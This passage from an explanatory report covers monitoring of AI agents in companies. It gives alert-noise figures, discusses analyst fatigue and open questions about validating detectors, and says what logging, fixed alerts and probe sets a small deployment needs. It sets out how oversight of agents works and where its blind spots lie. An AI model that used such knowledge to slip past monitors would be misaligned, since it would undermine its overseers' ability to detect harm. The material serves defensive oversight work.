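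Most of the time spent reading alerts could be wasted. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports on about 73,000 security alerts triggered by AI tools and agents. Of these, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were real but unexploited risks, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came from an organisation's own agent. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all the "critical" verdicts, and it was triggered by a coding agent setting up its working environment. Fishbein's employer, Intezer, sells automated alert triage and sorted the alerts itself, so the exact shares should be treated with caution. Still, they show that a count of flags doesn't measure how many are real risks or attacks.

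An analyst who closes hundreds of harmless alerts is likely to pay less attention to the next one. Respondents to the Abnormal AI survey most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half said that an anomaly of any kind typically took at least four hours from detection to repair.

There is also little research on which detectors are worth having. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* acknowledges that much current practice comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. It lists the number of transcripts needed to validate a detector as an open question.

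A small deployment can often do without statistical alerts. If an agent handles 200 tickets a week and refuses 3%, a person can read all six refusals, along with the unfinished tickets and 20 of the others, in an hour or two. That person would have noticed the possible break-in in Maria's ticket, which a count of refusals would not show.

A company can leave out anomaly detectors, baselines for each principal and a separate grader if its agent has its own account, uses only a few systems, doesn't pass work to other agents, and needs a person's approval for anything hard to undo. The company should still record the principal, target system, outcome code, time and versions for every action, because it cannot recover them later. It also needs a few fixed alerts for events that should never happen, and a short probe set to run after each change.

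How much attribution an agent needs depends more on the harm it could do than on the number of tickets it handles. An agent that handles ten requests a week but can change payroll records or create administrator accounts needs verified principals and delegation numbers from the start, because a single wrong action could do serious harm. A low-risk agent needs statistical alerts only once people can no longer read all its refusals.
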